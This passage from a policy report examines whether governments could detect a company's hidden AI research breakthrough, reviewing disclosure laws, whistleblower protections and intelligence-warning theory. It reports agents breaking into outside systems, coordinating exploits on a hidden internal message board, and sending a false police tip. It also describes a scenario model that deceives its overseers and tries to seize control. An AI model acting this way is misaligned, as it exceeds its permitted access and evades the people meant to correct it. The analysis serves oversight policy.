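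According to the same study, a rational actor would hide its activity if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is less than the chance of escaping detection, multiplied by the gain. If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a better than 90 per cent chance of catching the actor to deter it. A company that expected a decisive strategic advantage might value the gain at far more than nine times any fine.

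The leading companies have little need to risk hiding a data center. They can build one openly and use it both to serve customers and to do secret research.

### Progress without new buildings

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a company could go through an intelligence explosion without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders have mostly judged AI progress by the models companies release and the hardware they buy. A company might stop releasing its best models, because a model that can replace scarce and expensive researchers may be worth more used in-house than sold, and because rivals learn less from a model they cannot use. If progress then came from better software on the same chips, hardware purchases would not reveal it either, so the explosion "may not produce any externally visible warning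 shots."

Evidence about how companies use their models internally is limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

Holding a model back for a fixed time hides more progress when research is faster. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then imagine that AI systems doing research raise this to nine times, so that a year of progress at the old pace takes six months. If a company always held its models back for six months, its internal methods would be about 1.7 times as efficient as those behind its newest public model at the old pace, and three times as efficient at the new one.

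Stix and colleagues call this change a tripling of the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed of research. Tripling the speed would make algorithms 27 times as efficient each year, and the gap between the internal and public models would be more than fivefold.

Outsiders would still see the public models improve faster, but six months late. In the fast case, the government has 14 months, so waiting six months for the first sign would use up more than 40 per cent of its time. If officials then took as long as before over the other three steps, they would finish five months late.

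The argument about hardware is largely right, although companies are unlikely to stop buying chips. According to Epoch, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An official who treated rapid hardware growth as a warning sign would have been on alert for more than two years. A software intelligence explosion would be hard to notice even if the company kept building, because the construction boom would look much the same without one.

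Outsiders might still get some warning. Experiments need chips, so a company whose models had taken over its research would be tempted to divert computing power from its customers. Customers might notice higher prices or tighter limits on use, though an ordinary shortage would have the same effect. Diverting it would also reduce the company's revenue just when its research had become most expensive.

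### What outsiders learned in 2026

GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. Nobody could have inferred this from the size of OpenAI's data centres. Such work can also be very quick. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quarterly filings and occasional satellite images are poorly suited to detecting work that takes less than four days.

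Yet the public did learn about both results, because OpenAI wanted it to. Mathematical results are convenient to publicize because a computer can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Officials who read the December papers could conclude that OpenAI's internal model was extraordinarily good at mathematics, but not how long the company had had it or how much of the company's AI research it was doing. The results suggest that internal progress doesn't stay completely hidden, but that the company controls what outsiders find out.

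Anthropic's Mythos reached public attention in a similar way. Staff had to use the model to discover how good it was at finding software weaknesses, so they knew about a dangerous ability before the public did. Anthropic chose when to tell the public and did not wait for a general release. But a hacking tool threatens other companies' software, and those companies need a warning to protect themselves. A developer would have less reason to disclose a model that was unusually good only at AI research.

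Independent confirmation takes longer still: METR's judgement of Anthropic's July models took 16 weeks to appear.

OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October is a useful test because research stopped instead of speeding up. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Outsiders would have struggled to detect this from physical signs. Customers can keep using existing models while training is stopped. Epoch says that data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a temporary dip would not stand out. Epoch's record of Colossus 2, one of the best-documented sites, has entries six to twelve weeks apart even for the months of fastest growth, so an eleven-day pause could easily fall between two of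 them.

A utility with detailed readings might have noticed a change in OpenAI's power use without knowing what it meant. This is a problem for the pacing agreements that OpenAI and others have proposed, because a government that cannot see a pause from outside cannot check whether a company has kept a promise to pause.

The accidents that led OpenAI to pause are better evidence against Stix and colleagues. Before the August pause, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company can't easily hide a break-in on someone else's computers. An unreleased model can reveal its abilities to outsiders by doing something its developer never intended. But officials can't rely on accidents for information, and a developer that got better at containing its models would have fewer accidents.

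### Why companies reveal as much as they do

Competition for customers is probably the strongest pressure towards openness. A company can sell an older model and keep a better one for itself, but only while no rival sells something better. When several companies are level, each has to release a model close to its best or lose business. The gap between internal and public models should therefore be smallest in a close race and widen when one company pulls ahead. Officials would then have the poorest view of the leading company, even though they would have more reason to worry about it than about its rivals.

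Investors also want evidence, and SpaceX's filing disclosed the number of processors in Memphis and its agreements to supply Anthropic with computing power. OpenAI will have to make similar disclosures if it lists its shares in 2027 as planned. These documents give a government reliable figures on money and equipment, the same things it can most easily estimate from satellite images. But a company can tell investors that AI is making its researchers more productive without saying whether the models are helping those researchers or replacing them.

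Researchers want recognition, and a laboratory that published nothing for years would find it harder to recruit them. Safe Superintelligence faces less pressure to disclose its work because its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, so it has no customers to satisfy until then. It still has to persuade investors and recruits that it is making progress. Stix and colleagues think it very likely that all its earlier systems, including any that people might regard as AGI, will stay inside the company.

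*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and careless talk, as a highly feasible way to detect secret AI work. Employees can reveal what the models are doing, which no satellite can see, but they may not speak in time. The remark about Anthropic's model of May 2022 appeared in 2023, after the world had already seen from ChatGPT what such a model could do. The delay was at least seven months, half the time a government would have in the fast case.

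## What companies tell governments

Officials can get companies to report on their own work rather than wait for an employee to speak up. What officials learn depends mostly on what triggers the report. If a company reports when it starts training a model, officials hear about the model before it exists, but if it reports only on release, they may never hear about a model it keeps for its own use. The table lists the main rules and agreements in the United States and Europe, including one that no longer applies.

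| Rule or agreement | Trigger | What the company provides | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (ended January 2025) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to | Plans, security measures, safety test results | Commerce Department | Ongoing reports | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
| US testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | A major new model | Access for testing | A testing centre in the Commerce Department | Before and after release | None |
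| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Advanced hacking ability | Access for testing | Several federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Training or deploying a frontier model | Reports on safety controls | A committee of the company's own board | None | None |
| California's SB 53, internal use | The company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of the assessment | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another schedule the company sets | Up to $1 million per violation |
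| California's SB 53, incidents | A "critical safety incident" | A short report | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident | A report | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | A notification | European Commission | Two weeks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

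### Washington's rules from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), would have been the most useful of these for catching the project in the scenario. Companies training or intending to train a model above the threshold had to report their plans, explain how they protected the weights and share their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power. These requirements applied even if a company never released its model. The company in the scenario would have had to report its model before training finished in March, and later its successor. But the order did not specifically require companies to report how much of their research their models were doing.

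In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. When Trump signed a new order on AI in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien 2026, Associated Press).

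In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, access to major new models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include every frontier developer. NIST's testing unit, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). The post describes the result as a practical checkpoint that no law requires.

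The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about hacking. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence or pre-clearance.

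The requested period was 90 days in an earlier draft of the executive order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off a signing event in May because he disliked the text. He said America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday.

The order could miss a model that is an excellent AI researcher but doesn't reach the hacking threshold, although the two abilities overlap because both depend on skill with code. It could also miss a model that is never released, because the 30 days are counted back from a release. The Congressional Research Service adds that a major developer could decline to take part.

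In practice, refusing has looked risky. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the general launch came in July. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". Companies also face a quieter pressure, according to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* in the newsletter hightechir, because they can find out whether a secret threshold covers their models only by talking to the government.

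A company that is content to keep its best model in-house escapes this pressure.

### The framework nobody outside has read

According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews on 1 August 2026 and showed it to selected companies, most of them large. They did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a Washington nonprofit that favours stronger AI rules, and more than two dozen other groups sent the president a letter asking him to release it. Signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the right-leaning Americans for Prosperity. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

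Most of what the public knows about Washington's AI rulebook comes from people briefed on it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the rulebook applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out models whose weights the developer publishes. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than early versions.

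That last request makes the results more useful to the public, since the government tests nearly the same model that customers will get. It doesn't help officials who want early notice of a breakthrough, because the company may have been using the model for months before the government tests it.

One provision of the framework does affect internal use. During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have only limited access to it. If so, a review could interrupt the company's research for up to 30 days. But the company decides when to submit the model, and the risk of interruption gives it a reason to submit late.

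### The September accord and the case for voluntary rules

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
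2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord's first layer starts during training, so the accord goes further than the June order by covering models that never reach the public. But the reports go only to the company's board. If the company in the scenario had followed the accord perfectly, its directors might have known by June that models were doing most of the research, but no official would have heard about it. The accord also carries no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

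Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Defenders of light rules argue that mandatory reviews could make America lose its lead over China, that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, and that the companies understand it better than regulators do. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues for disclosure and incident reports over prior approval, so that lawmakers can respond to risks that have actually appeared. Voluntary arrangements can also be quick. Washington went from an executive order to a working review process in about two months, while Congress was still discussing drafts.

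These are better arguments against licensing than against reporting, since a company does not have to stop training to send the government a few pages. Security is a more serious objection to reporting. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models would attract attackers. A foreign government that broke in could learn an American company's methods from the reports. Officials could reduce this danger by asking what share of the research a company's models do, but not how they do it.

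In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted compulsory, independent audits and examination of models before internal use as well as release.

### What the laws say about internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the law that deals most directly with models a company keeps for itself. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets, it must send the state's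 Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. A model that obediently does nearly all of a company's research without hurting anyone doesn't meet this definition. The company might discuss it in an assessment anyway, because such a model would be harder to control, but the law doesn't directly require companies to report how much of their research AI does.

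The law lets state officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but it doesn't mention passing on the internal-use summaries. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The office could therefore receive a worrying summary without the federal agencies that might act on it finding out.

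California also has few ways to check what companies tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The largest fine is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. By the deterrence rule in the previous section, a company that expected to gain $100 million by hiding something would be deterred only if its chance of getting caught were above 99 per cent.

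The law was in force throughout 2026, but its first results are not yet public. The first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Congress could still override parts of the law. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily suspend some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026).

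New York and Illinois have followed California, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The final text borrows heavily from California's SB 53 and appears to treat internal use the same way.

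The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which could happen before training ends, but the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine model providers from August 2026.

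Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market if a company builds it into a service it sells, but not if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used a secret model to design its next public chatbot could argue that the work was only research, and the Commission could reply that the work was essential to the product. The company has the easier argument until the chatbot is on sale.

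Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* observes that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI "systems", which are specific set-ups that people can put to use and in which the model is just one component. A voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap by setting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.

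### A project that never releases anything

Suppose the company in the scenario operates under the rules of December 2026. It finishes training in March and never releases the model, so the 30-day period before release never begins. CAISI's agreements cover major new models around the time of their release, and the European duties may not apply. Under the accord, the news goes to the board.

That leaves the summaries that companies send to California every three months. If the models take over the research just after a company has sent one, the next is due in September, three months later. Assume it describes the change clearly and someone passes it to Washington the same day. In the fast case, officials then need 13 months for the other three steps, so they finish after 16 months, two months too late. To finish in time, they would have to learn of the change less than a month after it happened.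 A quarterly report is too slow and a monthly one only just fast enough, even if every report is complete and honest.

A company with no products might not have to send the summaries, because its revenue could fall below the law's $500 million threshold. Safe Superintelligence, which has no products yet, is presumably exempt. Lawmakers chose a revenue test to spare small firms, but it also exempts well-funded laboratories that choose not to sell anything. The 2023 order had no such exemption, because it was based only on computing power.

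### How long companies took to report in 2026

Several accidents in 2026 show how slowly companies tell governments about embarrassing incidents. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, at least two months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

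In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site's operators marked it as spam, so it probably did no harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Some of this time was spent discovering what had happened, which a company has to do before it can report anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, but Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers later traced the behaviour back to early May. Agents that were struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, and these grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. The researchers described this publicly in August.

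A strict deadline would shorten only the delay after discovery. California's 15-day limit, for example, runs from when the developer discovers the incident. It might not have applied to the Medicare breach even if the breach had happened in California. A critical safety incident under SB 53 requires death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A health portal breach with minor effects probably doesn't qualify.

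These delays of two to three months are shorter than the five months in the scenario, but each accident had a victim who could have made it public before the company did. A company has less reason to report promptly when models take over its research, because there is no victim who would notice.

### Employees who speak up

An employee can tell officials things that no rule requires the company to report. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also protects them if they tell a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an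 internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who watched models take over the research might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it protects them when they report a violation of the law, and the company in the scenario may not have broken any.

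Companies can also ignore internal warnings. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the September accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings came early enough to be useful, but the executives who received them had reasons to continue the work.

Ten days later OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before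 safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent. Both could be partly true, since a company may have a fair rule about confidential information and still enforce it most eagerly against people who embarrass it. The effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee with worrying information now has to consider that three specialists lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator.

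SB 53 protects employees who report to a government office or to someone inside the company, but not those who report to outside evaluators such as METR. Officials may understand the information less well than METR would, so a legally protected report may take longer to convince anyone.

### Who should test the models

The United States has a testing centre, CAISI, but people disagree about whether it is independent enough and whether its role is large enough. The June order gave the main jobs to the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that this leaves NIST in a supporting role, even though NIST houses CAISI, the government's established team for evaluating models. It argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight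 under civilian control, similarly told Fortune that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

Moving the work to CAISI would not make it independent of the president. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic during the company's legal fight with the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress thinks another administration might have restricted the models too, but warns that a president could use secret reviews to hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. A company that fears this has a reason to show the testers as little as possible.

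CAISI also depends on the companies for access, because its agreements with them are voluntary and a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. A legal right to inspect models would remove that dependence. Fixed terms for CAISI's leaders and a duty to publish its methods would make it harder for the White House to pressure the centre. For officials trying to spot an intelligence explosion, the right to inspect matters more, because it could cover models that no company plans to release.

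### A proposal to report how much of the research AI does

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, information that the other channels leave out. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Carnegie's report names AI that fully automates AI research as a new problem that California will have to address. In November, the Center for American Progress called for a joint committee of Congress to deal with this problem (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

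Some companies already publish such figures. According to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that its models write more than 80 per cent of the code it adds to its software, up from low single figures in early 2025, and that AI leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development. OpenAI has reported that the work its agents do per researcher rose elevenfold in five months.

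These figures show that companies can measure AI's part in their research and publish the results without ruining their business. But the results depend heavily on the definition used. An official who saw only Anthropic's first figure would think the company had handed over most of its work to AI, while one who saw only the second would think people still led nearly three-quarters of it. OpenAI's figure measures growth, not a share, so it can't be compared with either. If each company picked its own measure, officials could not tell which was furthest ahead, and a company could switch to a more reassuring measure when the old one became alarming.

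The rule would also need to require frequent reports. If the work OpenAI's agents did per researcher kept growing as fast as it did in those five months, it would more than quadruple between quarterly reports.

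## Why warnings are or are not acted on

Even a full and honest report helps only if an official picks it out from everything else that reaches the office, accepts what it means, and makes a decision that will look foolish if the report is wrong. Scholars of surprise attack have studied these steps since the 1960s because the victims often had the information they needed.

### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack of 7 December 1941 surprised the United States even though its codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic cables. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, she concluded that officials could not tell the "signals" from the "noise", the mass of conflicting or mistaken information that reached them in the same weeks.

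A warning is easy to recognise after the event. In late 1941, much of the evidence fitted an attack on the Philippines or Malaya as well as it fitted one on Pearl Harbor. When Japan's aircraft carriers stopped using their radios, American naval intelligence lost track of them and assumed they were in home waters. Silence from a leading AI company is just as hard to interpret, since the company may have made a breakthrough or may have nothing to show.

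Some arithmetic shows why one good signal is rarely enough. Suppose officials put the chance that a company's models have taken over its research at 2 per cent. An employee then reports that they have, and officials think such a report is ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability, gives

odds after the report = odds before it × 10

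The first report raises the odds from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17 per cent. A second report of the same quality raises it to 67 per cent, and a third to 95 per cent. Officials who want to be 95 per cent sure must wait for three employees to come forward. If the three have been talking to one another, their reports may be little stronger as evidence than one report.

Waiting for that much certainty is a mistake when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. Let *L* be the loss from leaving a dangerous project alone and *C* the loss from halting a harmless one. Halting is the better choice when the probability of danger is above

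*C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is ten times *C*, that threshold is 9 per cent. The officials should then act on the first report, even though about five in six such reports would be false. A milder step, such as sending inspectors, does less harm if the report is false, so officials can justify it on weaker evidence.

People rarely behave this way. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that they fail to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too late. He also blamed internal disagreements that prolong decisions, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). That last failure is a particular risk with AI companies, because the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Pentagon and the state of California each see a different part of what the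 companies do.

### Leaders who hear a warning and dismiss it

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the major failures had less to do with analysts missing something than with the psychology of leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He thought better ways of filtering information, which Wohlstetter's account might suggest governments need, would not be enough.

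Officials sometimes have a good reason to discount a warning, such as an earlier false alarm. Israel's military command considered war more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. No war came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues and could not persuade them in October, when he was right. An agency that followed the rule above would soon have the same problem, because most of the projects it halted would turn out to be harmless.

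A warning that works can also look like a mistake. If an attacker calls off an invasion because the victim has mobilised, the analysts who predicted the invasion appear to have been wrong. If a company slowed its research after a visit from officials, nobody could prove what would have happened otherwise.

Sceptics, by contrast, build excellent track records. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues told him year after year that war was coming, and he denied it every time. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He missed both world wars but was right in about 96 per cent of those years.

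Betts doubted that reorganisation would help much. Leaders lack the time for many of the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always considering the worst case, and the remedies create new problems. In his notes, he describes two failures with such opposite causes that a rule preventing either one would have made the other more likely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the October 1973 war, officials disregarded raw warnings because analysts had concluded in their finished work that war was unlikely.

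He also noted that leaders who are not experts struggle to choose between experts who disagree. This is a serious problem with AI, because a president who asked several good economists whether a software intelligence explosion was possible would get different answers.

The American government has considered the danger at a high level and then given it less weight. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that in 2022 he began a planning exercise for the arrival of AGI. Officials from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments and the intelligence director's office met in the White House Situation Room and played out what America and China might do. The details are classified. In 2025 Dean Ball, who had just left the Trump White House, told the magazine that most people in the administration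 thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". An election can therefore undo part of a government's preparation, even if the files remain. Washington has since tightened its oversight of AI, but mainly because of hacking.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can prevent a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

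*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have predicted what it would do to the air or to daily life. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so many other things depended on cars that they had become hard to change.

Collingridge thought people could manage the problem by preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it easily. By that standard, publishing a powerful model's weights is a poor decision even if the model seems safe, because the developer can never take them back. Internal use is easier to correct, provided the company keeps full records of what the model does and has tested a way to stop it.

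Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that people who cannot predict the harm cannot know how much flexibility to buy. They may reasonably accept less flexibility when time is short, as in the race to the Moon. Every company in an AI race can make the same argument. Croy answers that people can usually predict a technology's effects to some degree, and more accurately as they gain experience with it.

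Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rules usually lagged behind technology but often caught up. Regulators did well with new machines that caused harm in familiar ways, such as emitting known pollutants. They also did well with civil aviation and, in Parson's view, nuclear power, because a few competent organisations ran the facilities and could build in several layers of protection.

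Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few facilities and skilled operators. But nearly everyone agreed that reactors were dangerous enough to need strict control, and there is no such agreement about AI research. AI also has the features that Parson found hardest to manage, including new causes of harm, broad and poorly defined abilities, and effects that depend on how people and governments react. He counts late regulation as a success only where natural systems could tolerate the delay without sudden or irreversible damage. A government faced with a finished AGI could not expect to clean up afterwards, as governments did with polluting cars.

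*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, points out that AI, unlike early space travel, mostly changes activities that existing authorities already cover. This is more reassuring about AI in banks and hospitals, which have regulators, than about research inside an AI company, for which few officials have any clear responsibility.

Collingridge also assumed that society would learn what was wrong with a technology as people used it. If only the developer uses a model, nobody else learns about its problems this way. The government still loses its ability to control the project over time, as in Collingridge's dilemma, but without gaining that knowledge.

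### A test of the government on paper

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) looks for the points where the US government's response to an AI emergency would break down. In the main scenario, a company's existing models already make its research two to three times as fast, and a new model makes it ten times as fast. The company's leaders know this could start an intelligence explosion, but they hand the new model a large part of the research because they fear a less careful rival will get there first.

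Tests show that the model will soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the leaders refuse. Within a few days to a few months, the model is far more intelligent than the best human scientists, and its predecessors have designed most of the controls on it. It persuades executives to give it more computing power and eventually tries to seize control from humanity.

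In the scenario, national security officials have heard of intelligence explosions but consider China and the misuse of AI more urgent. A few employees are alarmed and would talk to the government, but they do not know whom to call. The danger here comes from the AI itself, whereas in a private fait accompli it might come from the AI's owners. Wasil and colleagues discuss that possibility in only a short paragraph, in which a company's leaders use an AI they fully control to overpower the government. Officials would need much the same early information in both cases.

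The study suggests five sources of information: regular (perhaps monthly) interviews with researchers at the top three to five companies, government tests of models, formal reports from companies, whistleblowers, and public online discussion among AI specialists.

According to the study, within 48 hours of detecting an intelligence explosion, officials should halt further development of the model, secure its weights against theft, and bring together experts on AI and national security. Over the following weeks to years, the government would probably nationalise the most dangerous research. It would also seek a treaty with China if inspectors could verify one, and otherwise try to limit China's access to chips and research secrets.

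The timing example earlier allowed ten months for deciding and acting, so 48 hours may sound unrealistic. It could be possible if somebody had settled beforehand what counts as an emergency and who gives the order. Wasil and colleagues found that nobody had. They describe gaps at three stages:

- **Detection:** Companies had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not a worrying ability that staff noticed in the course of their work.
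- **Escalation:** A junior official who received a warning might not know where to send it, and a senior one might not see why skill at AI research was a security threat.
- **Response:** Officials had barely begun to consider many of the dangers, and their options would shrink sharply if someone stole the weights.

The table compares the study's ten recommendations with the public record in December 2026.

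| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with companies' staff | No requirement; METR, a private body, has interviewed staff at Anthropic |
| A hotline staffed by AI security specialists | No federal one publicly known; California protects some employees who report dangers |
| Government inspectors based inside companies | None publicly known |
| A federal AI emergency unit | None publicly known; a Pentagon committee has the task of forecasting AI progress |
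| More expertise and awareness | Much improved on hacking, less on automated research |
| Plans with "red lines" that trigger them | A secret framework for reviewing models near release; no public plan for runaway research |
| Regular emergency drills | None publicly known |
| Protection of model weights | Mostly left to companies |
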